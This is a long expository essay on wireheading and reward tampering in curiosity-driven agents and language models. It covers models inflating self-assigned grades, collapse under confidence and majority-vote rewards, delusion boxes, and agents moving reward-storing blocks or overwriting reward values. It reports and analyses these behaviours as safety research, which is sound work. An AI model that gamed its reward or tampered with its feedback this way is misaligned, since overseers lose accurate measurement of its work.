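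Africa and Ting assume that the wireheading action is available in every state and always gives an expected reward of 1, and that no task-focused action gives an expected reward above some limit r_task, which is below 1. An agent that wireheads at every step has a total of 1/(1 − γ). If it takes one task-focused action and then does the best it can, its total is at most

r_task + γ/(1 − γ)

The difference is at least 1 − r_task, which is positive for every discount factor. If honest work can earn at most 0.9, the agent gives up at least 0.1 in reward with each step of it.

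The result follows almost directly from the assumptions, so it is mainly useful for identifying what must be true for wireheading to be the best policy. The noisy TV does not meet these conditions. The remote control changes the picture on the screen, which is part of the state of the world, and the agent's observation changes only because the picture changes. By this definition, pressing the button is a task-focused action. It also works only near the TV, and it does not give the highest reward available, since the first step into a new corridor gives more.

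The comparison with reward tampering holds well for a language model that grades its own work. The model writes an answer y and then a grade g between 0 and 1, which is its reward, so it can get the maximum reward by writing a 1 after any answer, however bad.

Africa and Ting trained two small models, Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B, on three tasks: deciding whether a film review was positive or negative, single-digit arithmetic, and summarising a news article in one sentence. An automatic measure, ROUGE, scored the summaries. Each run lasted 500 rounds and cycled through 100 examples. There were three versions of the training:

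- **Control.** The model answered, and the reward was the true score.
- **Honest.** The model answered and graded itself, but the reward was still the true score.
- **Selfgrade.** The model answered and graded itself, and its grade was the reward.

On summaries, Llama's reward in the Selfgrade version rose to about 0.95 while its accuracy stayed near 0.05. In the Control version, both were about 0.20. Language models may overrate themselves even without an incentive, so the Selfgrade result has to be compared with the Honest version. Grade inflation, the average grade minus the average accuracy, was about 0.92 on summaries in the Selfgrade version and about 0.55 in the Honest version. Control over the reward therefore accounts for roughly 0.37 of the inflation. In Selfgrade training on film reviews, which have a clear right answer, inflation was only about 0.20. Mistral inflated its grades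 on arithmetic but kept an accuracy of 0.75, so a model can give itself undeserved grades and still do the task.

The experiment covers two small models and one very simple trick, but it isolates what the TV case lacks, which is the ability to set the reward freely. The agent's own network produces the reward in both cases, but the language model can write any grade, whereas the curious agent cannot give itself 10 bits for a picture that it predicted.

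### Rewarding a model for its own confidence

Another group of training methods falls between these two cases. They score a language model's answers without access to correct ones, which are expensive to collect and harder to obtain as models improve. *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (2026), a survey, uses the term "intrinsic certainty" for rewards that turn the model's own predictions into a score with no reference answer. One such reward is the average log probability that the model gave to the words it wrote:

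r = (1/T) Σ log p(yₜ | x, y₁ … yₜ₋₁)

Here x is the question, yₜ is the t-th word or piece of a word, and T is the length of the answer. Apart from the averaging, this is the surprise reward with its sign reversed. *Maximizing Confidence Alone Improves Reasoning* (2025) notes that exploration methods mostly maximise entropy, while its own method rewards a model for reducing entropy and improves the model's reasoning.

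The source of the outcomes matters more than the sign. In front of the TV, the predictor supplies the probabilities p, but the picture comes from the true probabilities q. A language model draws its words from its own p. The average surprise is then the entropy H(p), so the reward averages −H(p), which the model can raise just by becoming more certain. Suppose it is choosing between four answers with probabilities of 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and 1/8. The average reward is −1.75 bits. If training moves all the probability to one answer, the reward rises to zero, its maximum, whether or not that answer is right.

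A related method uses a majority vote. The model answers the same question many times, and each answer that matches the most common one earns a reward of 1. This can work well for a while. In *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?*, Shafayat, Tajwar and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B this way and at best roughly doubled its accuracy on unseen competition problems. With two of their three sets of training problems, it did about as well as a model trained on the correct answers.

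On the third set, a harder collection of about 17,000 problems, however, accuracy peaked after 400 to 600 training steps. Then the reward jumped and accuracy collapsed. The model was writing almost random text, followed by the same final answer to nearly every question. *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* (2026) gives an example from a smaller model, Qwen2.5-3B. In its reasoning, the model correctly worked out how to prepare a sugar solution for one question and the top speed of a wheel for another, but it gave 0 as its final answer to both. It received full reward because all its attempts agreed on 0.

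In *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?*, He, Zuo and colleagues (2026) tested five rewards on Qwen3-1.7B, four based on confidence and one on majority vote. Performance rose and then fell with all five, and even with the most stable settings they could find, the model collapsed after about 1,000 steps. They explain this with an idealised update for the majority-vote reward, which multiplies the odds of the majority answer by e^(1/β), where β is the strength of a penalty for moving away from the previous model. With β = 1, an answer that starts at a probability of 0.6 goes to 0.80, 0.92 and 0.97 in three updates. Real updates are smaller but go in the same direction, and the formula does not depend on whether the answer is correct. He and colleagues also trained the model on 25 problems, one at a time, with a confidence reward. Training changed whether the model's preferred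 answer was correct in only three cases, and in the other 22 it just strengthened the initial preference.

That analysis treats one problem at a time, so it does not explain why a model would give the same answer to all of them. *Collective Dynamics of Self-Reinforcement* (Ding, 2026) attributes this to shared parameters. With N training problems, each problem's own parameters receive about 1/N of the training signal, while a parameter that shifts every answer in the same direction receives signal from all of them. More problems give the shared shift more time to grow before the individual answers settle. In a small Transformer, removing the shared direction prevented the collapse to a single answer, and restoring it brought the collapse back.

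Programming tasks show a similar pattern. Jin, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *When Do Intrinsic Rewards Work for Code Reasoning?*, trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model separately with each of four confidence rewards. Over about 100 steps, self-certainty scores rose from 23.8 to between 30.6 and 36.2, and answers shrank from about 7,300 tokens to between 731 and 1,049. One version briefly reached 16.6% on a coding benchmark, slightly above the 15.4% that a model trained on real test results reached later. But none of the gains from confidence rewards lasted, and the model trained on self-certainty had fallen to 9.3% by step 200.

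### What can contradict the reward

A curious agent's reward for surprise falls as its predictor learns, to a minimum set by how unpredictable the world is. A reward for confidence instead rises as the model trains on it, and the model can reach the maximum without learning anything about the world.

Freezing the part of the agent that computes the reward helps in only one of the two cases. When Shafayat and colleagues took their majority answers from a fixed early copy of the model instead of the one in training, the training became much more stable. *Co-rewarding* (2025) also traces the collapse to a reward that the policy itself produces, and reduces the collapse by separating the reward from the current policy. Freezing would not help the agent at the TV, because a frozen predictor that knew the odds would still give an average reward of 2 bits per step.

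Feeding a model its own output is not enough to cause the problem. *Temperature, Not Knowledge* (2026) points out that if a model trains on exact samples from its own distribution, the expected change is zero. In its experiments, the entropy of the model's outputs stayed flat over five rounds, each a single pass over such samples. But choosing the training data by the model's own confidence made overconfidence worse, though this was tested with only one random seed.

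It is also not a problem in itself for a model's self-assessment to enter its reward. *Beyond Binary Rewards* (2025) has a model state its confidence in each answer, and combines a reward for correctness with a penalty equal to the squared difference between the stated confidence and the outcome, which is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. The model chooses the confidence it states, but the penalty also depends on whether the answer is right. If an answer has a 5% chance of being right, the average penalty is 0.95 for claiming certainty and 0.0475 for stating 5%. Training with this reward improved the match between confidence and accuracy while keeping accuracy high.

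The surprise reward has a similar outside check, because the world supplies the picture that the predictor has to match. The cases therefore come out differently on the tests of separation, cause, process and reading:

| Case | Reward separate from the intended objective | Agent causes it | Agent changes the reward process | Reading is false |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Noisy TV | Yes | Yes | No | No |
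| Self-assigned grade | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Majority vote, after collapse | Yes | Yes | Partly | Yes, if the vote stands for the right answer |
| Confidence reward, after collapse | Yes | Yes | Partly | No |

The experimenters connected the self-grading model's grade to its reward, so the model did not break into its reward process. But it gives that process a false value, as the robot does when it covers its camera. In the entries marked "partly", the model's influence is less direct. Its votes or probabilities are part of the measurement, and training on its own answers changes them without any separate act of interference. A majority for 0 is a false reading if the designer uses the vote to estimate the correct answer. A confidence reward, like the surprise reward, accurately measures a quantity that is no longer useful.

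All four agents compute their own reward, so premise 1 cannot be what makes any of them a wireheader. Without that premise, the argument about the TV depends on the separation between reward and learning, and on a definition of wireheading broad enough to require only that separation.

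## Delusion boxes and agents that seek surprise or knowledge

A delusion box is a hypothetical device that gives an agent full control over what it observes. In *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents* (2011), Ring and Orseau argued that agents seeking reward, a goal or correct predictions would all deceive themselves by using the box, while an agent seeking knowledge would not keep using it. Curious agents therefore seem less prone to wireheading than most. But the argument assumes that the agent can foresee what the box will show. If the box could produce noise, an agent that seeks surprise would use it for the same reason that it watches the noisy TV.

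### The box and four agents

Ring and Orseau's agents are variations on AIXI, a mathematical ideal of an agent that considers every world a computer program could generate, gives simpler programs more weight, and plans for the greatest expected reward. No real computer could run AIXI, but it is useful here because a failure in such an agent must come from what it seeks rather than from a lack of intelligence.

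In the model, the world is a program that takes the agent's actions and outputs observations. The agent starts with some degree of belief in each possible program, and after each observation it rules out every program that would have output something else. The symbol ρ(h) stands for the total initial belief in the programs that fit the history h, meaning all the actions and observations so far. This total starts at 1 and falls as the agent rules programs out.

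The delusion box stands between the agent and the rest of the world, which Ring and Orseau call the inner environment. When the inner environment produces an observation oᵉ, the box converts it into the observation that the agent receives:

o = d(oᵉ)

The agent writes the code for d. Each of its actions has two parts, a program for the box and an ordinary action on the inner environment. The box passes everything through unaltered until the agent changes the program. It can alter everything the agent sees, unlike the self-delusion function in Everitt and Hutter's later model, which could alter only the reward.

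The box represents any shortcut like this that an agent might find in the real world, such as reprogramming the hardware that gives out its reward. Hibbard (2012) points out in *Model-based Utility Functions* that Ring and Orseau's arguments use formal notation but are not complete proofs.

The four agents plan in the same way but have different utility functions, the formulas that give the value of each history:

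- The reward seeker finds a reward between 0 and 1 in each observation, and adds up its rewards over a fixed number of steps.
- The goal seeker gets 1 when its observations show that it has reached its goal, which can happen only once. Each step of delay halves the value.
- The prediction seeker gets 1 for each observation that it predicts correctly.
- The knowledge seeker gets −ρ(h), counted at a fixed distance in the future. Its utility is highest when its observations have ruled out as much as possible.

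### Which agents use it

The reward seeker can program the box to show a reward of 1 at every step, but it may not be sure that the box exists. Let P be the probability it assigns to the box, and r the average reward it expects if the box exists but it leaves the box alone. If it tries to use the box, its average reward is at least P, even if it gets nothing when there is no box. If it doesn't try, its average reward is at most

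P × r + (1 − P) × 1

because no world can pay more than 1 per step. Using the box is certainly better when

P > Pr + 1 − P

which rearranges to

P > 1/(2 − r)

An agent that expects an average reward of 0.5 without the box must use it once P passes 1/1.5, or two thirds. The threshold is one half for an agent that expects no reward without the box, and about 0.91 for one that expects 0.9.

These thresholds may be higher than necessary, because the calculation assumes that an agent would lose all its reward by trying to use a box that doesn't exist, when it might lose very little. If it lost nothing, any probability above zero that the box exists would be enough. The threshold stays below 1 for every r below 1, so a reward seeker that has explored enough to be nearly certain the box exists will always use it unless it already gets full reward.

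Whether the goal seeker uses the box depends partly on how much faster it can fake success than achieve it. If the box can show a convincing success in k observations and the honest route takes n actions, the agent will use the box when P exceeds 2^(k−n), and may do so at a lower P. For example, if the goal is to see an open safe, which the box can show in one step, and opening the safe takes five, the threshold is 2⁻⁴, or one in sixteen.

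The argument about the prediction seeker depends on how many mistakes it makes while learning. Each wrong prediction rules out at least half of the remaining belief, so an agent that starts with a belief of ρ(q) in the true program makes roughly −log₂ ρ(q) mistakes before learning that program. If that belief is 2⁻¹⁰⁰, the agent makes about 100 mistakes. But many programs contain a delusion box, and the agent's combined belief in all of them might be 2⁻¹⁰. After about ten mistakes, it would be convinced that a box exists without knowing much else about the world. It could then program the box to show something predictable and avoid the other 90 mistakes.

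The reward seeker needs to change only its reward, so it can still receive accurate information about everything else. The goal seeker and the prediction seeker have to replace their observations, so they lose accurate information about the world. Ring and Orseau compare the reward seeker to a human drug user, but note that it keeps its ability to reason.

The knowledge seeker gets less utility by using the box in this way. Suppose it considers 16 worlds equally likely, and eight of them contain a box. It programs the box to show a blank screen and then sees one. If the worlds without a box would have shown something else, it can rule them out, and ρ(h) falls from 1 to 1/2. A second blank screen rules out nothing, because all eight remaining worlds would show it. Observations from the inner environment can narrow the eight down to one, which brings ρ(h) to 1/16. The agent's utility is then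 −1/16, compared with −1/2 if it had stayed with the blank screen.

The agent learned from its first use of the box that the box was there, so Ring and Orseau conclude only that it will not use the box *consistently*. Their argument covers an ideal version of the agent that already plans with the true program, but they expect a learning version to behave similarly. They suggest that a knowledge seeker may be the best basis for artificial general intelligence, partly because it is the least likely of the four agents to deceive itself. Hibbard objects that this does little to help designers who want an agent to do something other than seek knowledge.

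### A box that tosses coins

The knowledge seeker's good behaviour depends on the assumptions that every world in the model is a deterministic program and that the agent can foresee the output of any code it gives the box.

Both matter because −ρ(h) rewards knowledge only indirectly. A low ρ(h) means that the agent thought the history improbable in advance, and −log₂ ρ(h) is the agent's total surprise, in bits, over every step so far. Ring and Orseau's knowledge seeker is therefore a kind of surprise seeker. In a deterministic world this makes no difference, because the agent can be surprised only by something it didn't know. Ring and Orseau also describe an agent that gets 1 whenever an observation differs from its prediction, which they say can't use the box to maximise its utility either.

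*Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (Hibbard, 2015) gives two conditions for this result. A knowledge seeker may prefer the environment to the delusion box if the box's code cannot generate all observations at random with equal probability and the agent cannot predict the environment. Code with no source of randomness meets the first condition.

If the box has a true random number generator, it can show one of four equally likely pictures at each step. In the example with 16 worlds, finding the box lowers ρ(h) to 1/2, and each random picture divides it by four. After two pictures it is 1/32, already below the 1/16 that complete knowledge of the world would give. After ten it is about one in two million. The agent has then almost reached the highest possible utility, but it has learned only that the inner environment contains a box.

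For a surprise-seeking agent, this box is like a noisy TV that can produce the maximum possible expected surprise. If an agent can receive n different observations, the average surprise it can expect from the next one is at most log₂ n bits. Noise that makes all n equally likely reaches that maximum. On a screen of 200 black or white pixels, the limit is 200 bits per step, and a box that sets each pixel by a coin toss reaches it. A new corridor could offer more expected surprise than the four-channel TV for a few steps, but nothing the agent expects to find in the inner environment can offer more than a box that makes every possible observation equally likely.

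AIXI and its relatives can calculate the output of any program they write, but a practical agent with a small predictor might not need true randomness to be surprised. If it could load an ordinary pseudorandom number generator into a delusion box, it would have an endless supply of surprise even in a fully deterministic world.

### Surprise and information in bits

Information gain rewards the agent for how much an observation changes its beliefs. Aslanides (2016), in *AIXIJS*, a thesis on simulating agents of this family, defines it as a fall in entropy:

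information gain = H(beliefs before) − H(beliefs after)

H is the entropy of the agent's beliefs about which hypothesis is true. It is zero when the agent is certain, and 1 bit when the agent is evenly divided between two hypotheses.

If an agent knows that a coin is fair, each toss has a surprise of 1 bit but an information gain of 0, because the agent has only one hypothesis about the coin and no outcome can change its belief in it.

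Now consider a coin that lands heads with a probability of either 0.9 or 0.1, where the agent thinks each equally likely. Before the first toss, heads and tails look equally probable, so the surprise is again 1 bit, but this time the agent learns about the coin's bias. If the coin lands heads, Bayes' rule raises the probability that it favors heads from 0.5 to 0.9, and the entropy of the agent's beliefs falls from 1 bit to about 0.47. The information gain is about 0.53 bits, and it would be the same for tails.

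Over further tosses, the expected values for the two coins are as follows:

| Toss | Fair coin: surprise | Fair coin: information | Biased coin: surprise | Biased coin: information |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0.53 |
| 2 | 1 | 0 | 0.68 | 0.21 |
| 3 | 1 | 0 | 0.59 | 0.12 |
| Much later | 1 | 0 | 0.47 | 0 |

These are averages, and a single toss can have a negative information gain. If the biased coin lands heads and then tails, the agent is evenly divided again, so the second toss has a gain of −0.53 bits. Over any number of tosses, though, the total gain can't exceed the 1 bit of uncertainty the agent started with.

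The difference between the two columns for the biased coin is always 0.47 bits, the entropy of a coin whose bias is known. The general rule is that

expected surprise = expected noise + expected information gain

where the expected noise is the entropy of the next observation under each hypothesis, averaged over the agent's beliefs. In a deterministic world the noise term is zero, so surprise and information gain have the same expected value. That is why Ring and Orseau could treat a surprise seeker as a knowledge seeker. Once the world contains noise, only the last term measures learning.

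Discounting makes the contrast larger. At a discount factor of 0.99, the fair coin yields 100 bits of surprise and no information, while the biased coin yields about 47.9 bits of surprise and just under 1 bit of information. A surprise seeker would therefore choose the fair coin, while an information seeker would start with the biased coin and soon have almost no reason to continue.

### From seeking surprise to seeking information

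*Universal Knowledge-Seeking Agents* (Orseau, 2011) proposed an agent whose only goal is to explore its world completely, so it needs no teacher to give it rewards. Aslanides calls the two versions of this agent the Shannon agent and the square agent. If ξ is the probability that the agent gave to an observation, the Shannon agent gets −log ξ, which is the surprise reward, and the square agent gets −ξ. In deterministic worlds, each agent's performance approaches the best achievable by its own standard. Aslanides notes that both generally fail in worlds with randomness, where a rich enough source of noise gives them more reward than exploring could.

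Orseau, Lattimore and Hutter (2013), in *Universal Knowledge-Seeking Agents for Stochastic Environments*, replaced surprise with information gain. They showed that the resulting agent does not count noise as information, avoids actions that lead to inescapable traps, and learns to predict the consequences even of actions it doesn't take. An agent that had only learned to predict its own routine, or that stayed in front of a screen, would not be able to make those predictions.

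The agent may never become completely certain. Aslanides's example is the hypothesis that emeralds are green now but will turn blue after next Tuesday. No observation before then can rule it out, and afterwards the same hypothesis with a later date can replace it. These results apply to an agent that updates its beliefs exactly, but a neural network that only estimates its information gain can still go wrong.

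AIXI gets no reward for surprise or information, and explores only when it expects the results to help it get more reward. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) contrasts this with bonuses for novelty or high-entropy observations, and explains that AIXI stops exploring once it is certain enough about its environment. AIXI would not keep watching a noisy TV that gave no reward, but it would still use a delusion box because it seeks reward.

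A reward-seeking agent can also stop exploring too early because it estimates that its current policy is good enough. To correct this, the mathematician Tor Lattimore designed BayesExp, an agent that pursues reward by default but switches to seeking information for a while when it expects to gain more than a threshold amount. Noise does not trigger this exploration because it adds nothing to the expected gain.

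### A noise trap and a wireheading tile

The AIXIjs software runs simplified versions of these agents in a web browser. Its standard world is a maze on a 10-by-10 grid of tiles. One tile is a dispenser, which gives a reward of 100 with a probability of 0.75 at each step, and each move carries a penalty of 1. According to *Universal Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* (Aslanides, Leike and Hutter, 2017), an agent can perceive only its reward and which of the four neighbouring tiles are walls, so it can't tell a dispenser from an empty tile until the dispenser gives a reward. The agents usually plan six steps ahead with a discount factor of 0.99, and in most experiments each agent had 50 runs of about 200 steps.

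For the noise trap, Aslanides placed a tile that produced random observations next to the agent's starting position. The observations came from a set so large that each one was less probable than anything the agent expected to find elsewhere. The Shannon agent and the square agent stopped exploring and watched the noise incessantly. The information seeker ignored the tile and explored the maze normally. The experiment demonstrates the theory more than it tests it, because Aslanides built the tile to trap the first two agents.

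The standard maze is more revealing because nobody designed it as a trap. Aslanides measured the share of reachable tiles that each agent had visited after 200 steps. In one condition the agents knew the layout and had to find only the dispenser, and in the other they had to learn the layout as well:

| Agent | Layout known | Layout unknown |
|---|---|---|
| Information seeker | 77% | 99% |
| Square agent | 66% | 87% |
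| Shannon agent | 66% | 73% |

When the layout was known, an agent that found the dispenser had nothing left to learn about the maze. The dispenser still gave rewards at random, so the two surprise seekers stayed there to watch. For the information seeker, every action was now worth the same, so it wandered at random. Some of its lead in this condition therefore comes from aimless walking. The results also varied widely between runs, with standard deviations of 21 to 30 percentage points.

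The lead was clearer when the layout was unknown, because the information seeker still had a reason to visit new tiles after finding the dispenser. But the Shannon agent also scored low there partly because the planning method needs an upper limit on utility. Surprise has no upper limit, so the Shannon agent had to use an arbitrary guess. The square agent, whose utility does have a limit, explored more.

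The surprise seekers also collected a lot of reward by staying at the dispenser. When the layout was known, they collected more on average than a reward-seeking agent with the same beliefs and planner. Aslanides expected the reward seeker to do at least as well and could not explain the result. Giving the reward seeker a larger planning budget did not help. Someone who looked only at the scores would have thought the two surprise seekers were the most successful agents in the maze, even though they were stuck on noise.

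The wireheading simulation uses a similar maze with one special tile. An agent that steps on it can alter its own sensors so that every later observation comes with a reward of about 10¹⁶, the largest whole number that JavaScript handles safely. Aslanides put a reward seeker in this maze, and it explored normally and looked for the dispenser until the special tile came within its planning range of six steps. It then went straight to the tile. After that, every action gave the maximum reward, so the agent had no incentive to do anything useful. As in Majha and colleagues' grid worlds, the experimenter had built in the opportunity to tamper.

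Aslanides tested the wireheading tile only on the reward seeker, so a curious agent's response has to be inferred from the agents' formulas. An information seeker might step on the tile once to find out what it did. If it already knew, it would have a good reason to stay away, since a constant reward would make the dispenser indistinguishable from an empty tile. A surprise seeker would also avoid the tile, because the dispenser's random rewards would no longer reach the agent. The noise tile would not attract a reward seeker, because it gives no reward.

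These two weaknesses can therefore occur separately. A reward seeker that ignores noise can still tamper with its sensors, and a surprise seeker can get stuck watching noise yet gain nothing from a tile that fixes its reward signal. This counts against treating the noisy TV as just another case of wireheading. The two can still overlap, though, because a surprise seeker would gain from tampering with its sensors if that produced noise.

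### The dark room

The prediction seeker is the mirror image of the surprise seeker. It can predict a fair coin only half the time, so tossing the coin for ever at a discount factor of 0.99 is worth 50 correct predictions. A blank screen is worth 100. It would program a delusion box to show nothing new, while a surprise seeker would program it to show nothing but novelty:

| Agent | Box with constant output | Box with random output |
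|---|---|---|
| Reward seeker | Uses it, with the reward set to 1 | No reason to use it |
| Prediction seeker | Uses it | Avoids it |
| Surprise seeker | Avoids it | Uses it |
| Information seeker | No use for it once understood | No use for it once understood |

The prediction seeker could get this result without a box by finding a dark, silent room, like the one in Schmidhuber's comparison with the white-noise screen, and staying there. Similarly, a standard objection to theories in which brains work to minimise surprise is that an animal that did nothing else ought to find a dark room and never leave. The best known of these theories is the neuroscientist Karl Friston's free-energy principle.

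Defenders of the principle reply that an animal is born expecting certain things, such as eating and moving about. A dark room soon violates these expectations, so staying there becomes surprising. This reply works only if some expectations stay fixed whatever the animal experiences. Ring and Orseau's prediction seeker has no fixed expectations and learns to predict whatever the box shows it, much as the language models trained on their own confidence became more confident in their own answers.

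The dark room and the constant box give the prediction seeker the same observations and the same utility. A noisy TV that fills the agent's view and a random box do the same for the surprise seeker. The agent has to rewrite its observations to use either box, but it only has to go somewhere and look to use the dark room or the TV. Since the utility is the same, tampering can be distinguished from watching only by what the agent does to get its observations.

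## Whether watching the TV is an act of tampering

Under premise 4, an agent is wireheading if it gains reward in a way unconnected to what the designer meant the reward to track. That covers the agent at the TV, but also the boat circling in the lagoon and the robot that hides dirt under the rug. In *Does Self-Evaluation Enable Wireheading in Language Models?*, Africa and Ting treat wireheading as the kind of reward hacking in which the agent interferes with the measurement itself. If they are right, premise 4 describes all reward hacking, and the argument also has to show that the agent at the TV tampers with its reward process. The obvious objection is that the agent changes nothing in that process.

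### Where each action enters

Everitt and Hutter analyse tampering with causal influence diagrams, in which arrows run from causes to effects. An agent can have a reason to influence something only if that thing lies on a path of arrows from one of its actions to its reward. For an agent with a remote control, the path is

button press → picture on the screen → camera image → prediction error → reward

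The action enters at the picture, which is part of the state of the world, and every later step works as the designer built it. The cleaning robot's intended path is similar:

motor command → dirt on the floor → camera image → dirt count → reward

When the robot covers its lens, it changes the camera image directly, without changing the floor. It can also overwrite its score, which changes the last step without going through any of the earlier ones.

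The arrows alone don't show which of these actions are tampering. A standard Markov decision process doesn't label any part of the world as the reward function, so Everitt and Hutter add that label, along with the conditions under which the designer expects the reward function to match the intended one. An agent tampers with its reward function if it influences the function by making one of those conditions fail.

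In one version of the grid world, the reward function is initially wrong and rewards the agent for collecting rocks instead of diamonds. A user stands on one of the tiles and corrects the function when the agent passes. The designer assumes that the agent won't walk around the user, so an agent that does this and keeps collecting rocks is tampering, even though it hasn't changed the reward function itself.

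This makes it harder to dismiss the TV as a case of tampering. The designer of a surprise reward also relies on the predictor's errors coming from ignorance rather than noise. The agent breaks that condition by choosing to stand in front of the TV, and while it stands there its predictor learns nothing about the rest of the maze.

The rock collector's reward depends on an uncorrected error in its reward function, but the curious agent's reward from the TV doesn't depend on anything missing from its predictor. If someone corrected the reward function, the rock collector would get no reward for its rocks. The curious agent would still get 2 bits of reward per step from the TV even if someone trained its predictor on the whole maze. This suggests testing other cases by asking whether the agent would keep its reward if an engineer restored the camera, predictor and code to the state the designer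 expected.

### From rustling leaves to a false reward

The test divides a series of seven cases, which starts with an agent that only looks at something and ends with one that sets its own reward:

| What the agent does | First thing it changes | Reward survives the repair | Tampering |
|---|---|---|---|
| Watches rustling leaves | Its own position | Yes | No |
| Presses the TV's remote control | The picture on the screen | Yes | No |
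| Fires at walls to make new pictures | The scene in front of it | Yes | No |
| Spins its camera at random | The direction of view | Yes | No, within limits |
| Projects noise into its camera | The link between room and image | No | Yes, input |
| Wipes its predictor's memory | The predictor | No | Yes, reward function |
| Overwrites the reward value | The reward | No | Yes, reward signal |

The wind moves the leaves, and the agent only chooses to look at them. Every exploring agent has to choose what to look at, so a definition of tampering that included this choice would cover all exploration.

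With the remote control, the agent causes the noise itself, but it does so by changing a screen on the wall. The needs-resetting action that Metoyer likens to the TV instead changes numbers that the reward function uses. Using the remote is more like farming, another behaviour in Metoyer's experiments. A farming agent repeatedly drops a key and picks it up again because each pick-up earns a reward, and it does this without altering the reward process. Firing at walls is much the same, except that the agent makes its own pictures without a TV.

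Spinning the camera is a kind of head-turning, which Everitt and Hutter's definition allows. It also earns less curiosity reward than one might expect, because the predictor receives the agent's action as an input. In a familiar room, the predictor can predict the view after a left turn even if the agent chose the turn at random. Spinning keeps earning reward only if the view is hard to predict for some other reason, such as a motor that slips at random or a predictor too weak to work out the next view. The definition stops allowing it when the camera spins so fast that every image is a blur, because the images then no longer show the room.

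An agent that shines random patterns into its own lens is tampering with its input, just as if it had glued a picture in front of the lens, because the image no longer shows the room. As with the TV, the camera still records the light that reaches it, and the predictor still can't foresee the pattern. But the projected noise follows the agent wherever it goes, whereas an agent in front of a TV can turn round and see the maze. In one of Everitt and Hutter's examples, an agent adds fake diamonds to its view, and these also follow it wherever it walks.

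The predictor's knowledge is part of the rule that turns an image into a reward, so an agent that erases that knowledge changes its reward function. The agent then gets rewarded for old sights as if they were new, even though the camera works and the observations are accurate. Overwriting the reward value bypasses the predictor as well, and is the only one of the seven cases that meets the strict definition of wireheading in *Clarifying wireheading terminology*.

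Tampering therefore begins somewhere between spinning the camera and projecting noise into it. The boundary is blurred because the camera and the TV are in the same room. An agent could push the TV towards itself until the screen touched the lens, and no single push would turn watching into tampering. The intended range of variation does little to locate the boundary, since few designers will have decided how much of the view a TV may fill.

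### The agent that kept firing

The third case is the weapon-firing agent from *Episodic Curiosity through Reachability*. Nikolay Savinov and colleagues trained it and several others in 3D mazes, with two-minute episodes and a new layout and new wall textures in each one. The agents had the simulator's standard nine actions, eight for moving and one for firing a weapon. Each time an agent reached the goal, it received 10 points and restarted at a random place.

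In the mazes where goals were hardest to reach, the agent rewarded for prediction error fired until it ran out of ammunition. The researchers had not chosen the available actions to cause trouble.

Their own method rewards the agent for views that take effort to reach. The agent stores views from the current episode in a memory, and a trained network estimates whether the present view lies within a few steps of each stored one. The bonus is

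b = α(0.5 − C)

where α sets the scale and C, between 0 and 1, is high if enough of the stored views are close by. The view after a shot is one step away from the view before it, so firing doesn't make a view count as new. The agent that used this bonus did not develop the firing habit.

Savinov and colleagues also removed the goal reward and measured how much of the maze each agent covered, with a score proportional to the number of grid cells it visited. The figures are averages over 30 runs:

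| Agent | Points from goals, distant start | Area covered, no goal reward | Area covered, no goal reward or weapon |
|---|---|---|---|
| No curiosity reward | 8.6 | 191 | 217 |
| Prediction error | 11.2 | 72 | 87 |
| Reachability, network trained beforehand | 24.7 | 475 | 492 |
| Reachability, network trained alongside the policy | 40.5 | 472 | 457 |

Without a goal reward, the prediction-error agent covered less than half as much ground as an agent with no reward at all. Taking away its weapon barely helped. Without it, the agent tended to get stuck near walls with varied textures, probably because a small movement changes the view most when a wall is close. This is a mild form of the spinning camera, and it shows that the agent could fall into a trap without a weapon or a TV.

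Savinov and colleagues stopped the firing by changing what the reward measured. They let the agent keep its weapon and did nothing to protect its camera or code. We would expect this fix to work if the agent was gaming a badly chosen reward. The evidence isn't conclusive, because changing the objective can sometimes also remove the reason to tamper, as it does for an agent that judges possible futures by its current reward function.

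### A reward kept in two blocks

In these mazes, the agent's actions could not affect the channel that delivered its reward. *REALab* (Kumar, Uesato and colleagues, 2020) describes a 3D world without that protection. An agent collects apples, and its reward is the distance between two blocks, measured along one axis. The blocks are ordinary objects that the agent can push or carry.

Suppose the first block is at position 0 and the agent earns a reward of 1. The system puts the second block at position 1, and the agent reads a reward of 1. If the agent carries the second block to position 5, it reads a reward of 5 until the system moves the block back. But the system always places the second block relative to the first block's original position, so if the agent carries the *first* block to −4, every later reward it reads is 4 points too high.

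In one task, small apples were worth 1 point each, and a large apple behind a locked door was worth 10. An ordinary reward-maximising agent ignored the apples, went straight to the blocks and carried them away. A second agent, which learned by imitating a demonstrator, collected apples and left the blocks alone. A third received advice on the value of each action and tried to maximise that value one step at a time. It mostly collected apples too, but whenever collecting an apple brought it next to a block, it picked up the block and carried it.

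The agent corrupts its reward with the same kind of movement it uses to collect an apple. The blocks are special only because the designer stores the reward in them. Kumar and colleagues can therefore measure tampering by comparing the value the system wrote with the value the agent read, without judging the agent's movements. If the agent watched the noisy TV, the two values would be equal.

This measure detects corruption but not its cause. An agent might knock a block out of place on its way to an apple, and Kumar and colleagues say they have no principled way to distinguish active tampering from a failure to keep the feedback system working. They suggest comparing an agent's corruption and performance with those of a baseline agent. The boundary may be even less clear in practice. An automated assistant that does an ordinary task, such as enlarging the text on a user's screen, may also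 make part of a feedback survey harder to notice.

As with the special tiles in the grid worlds, the researchers had to put the blocks within reach. When the blocks were too far from the apples, the agents did not explore enough to discover that moving the blocks had any effect.

### The predictor that the agent trains

The causal path for the TV left out the predictor's training:

action → camera image → predictor → later reward

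In Everitt and Hutter's model, the reward function has parameters that the agent's actions may change at each step. A curious agent's predictor consists of such parameters, and the agent changes them whenever it looks at something new. It therefore influences its reward function constantly, as the designer intended. This is a serious objection to the claim that the trapped agent leaves its reward process alone, because no working curiosity agent does. If the agent is not tampering, that must be because its influence on the reward function is appropriate.

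One possible standard is that the agent should have no influence on the learning process. Everitt and Hutter discuss such "uninfluenceable" processes, whose expected result is the same whatever the agent does. One way to build one is to use the reward function that would have resulted if the agent had followed a fixed, safe policy. For curiosity this would be self-defeating, because the predictor would learn only from what the safe policy would have seen. Any room that the safe policy never entered would become a curiosity trap, since it would stay surprising however often the agent visited it.

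Another possible standard is whether the influence raises the reward, but ordinary learning can raise it too. A rise might look suspicious because exploration normally lowers the reward for what the agent has already seen. Yet learning also raises the reward for the TV channel that the predictor first considered most likely.
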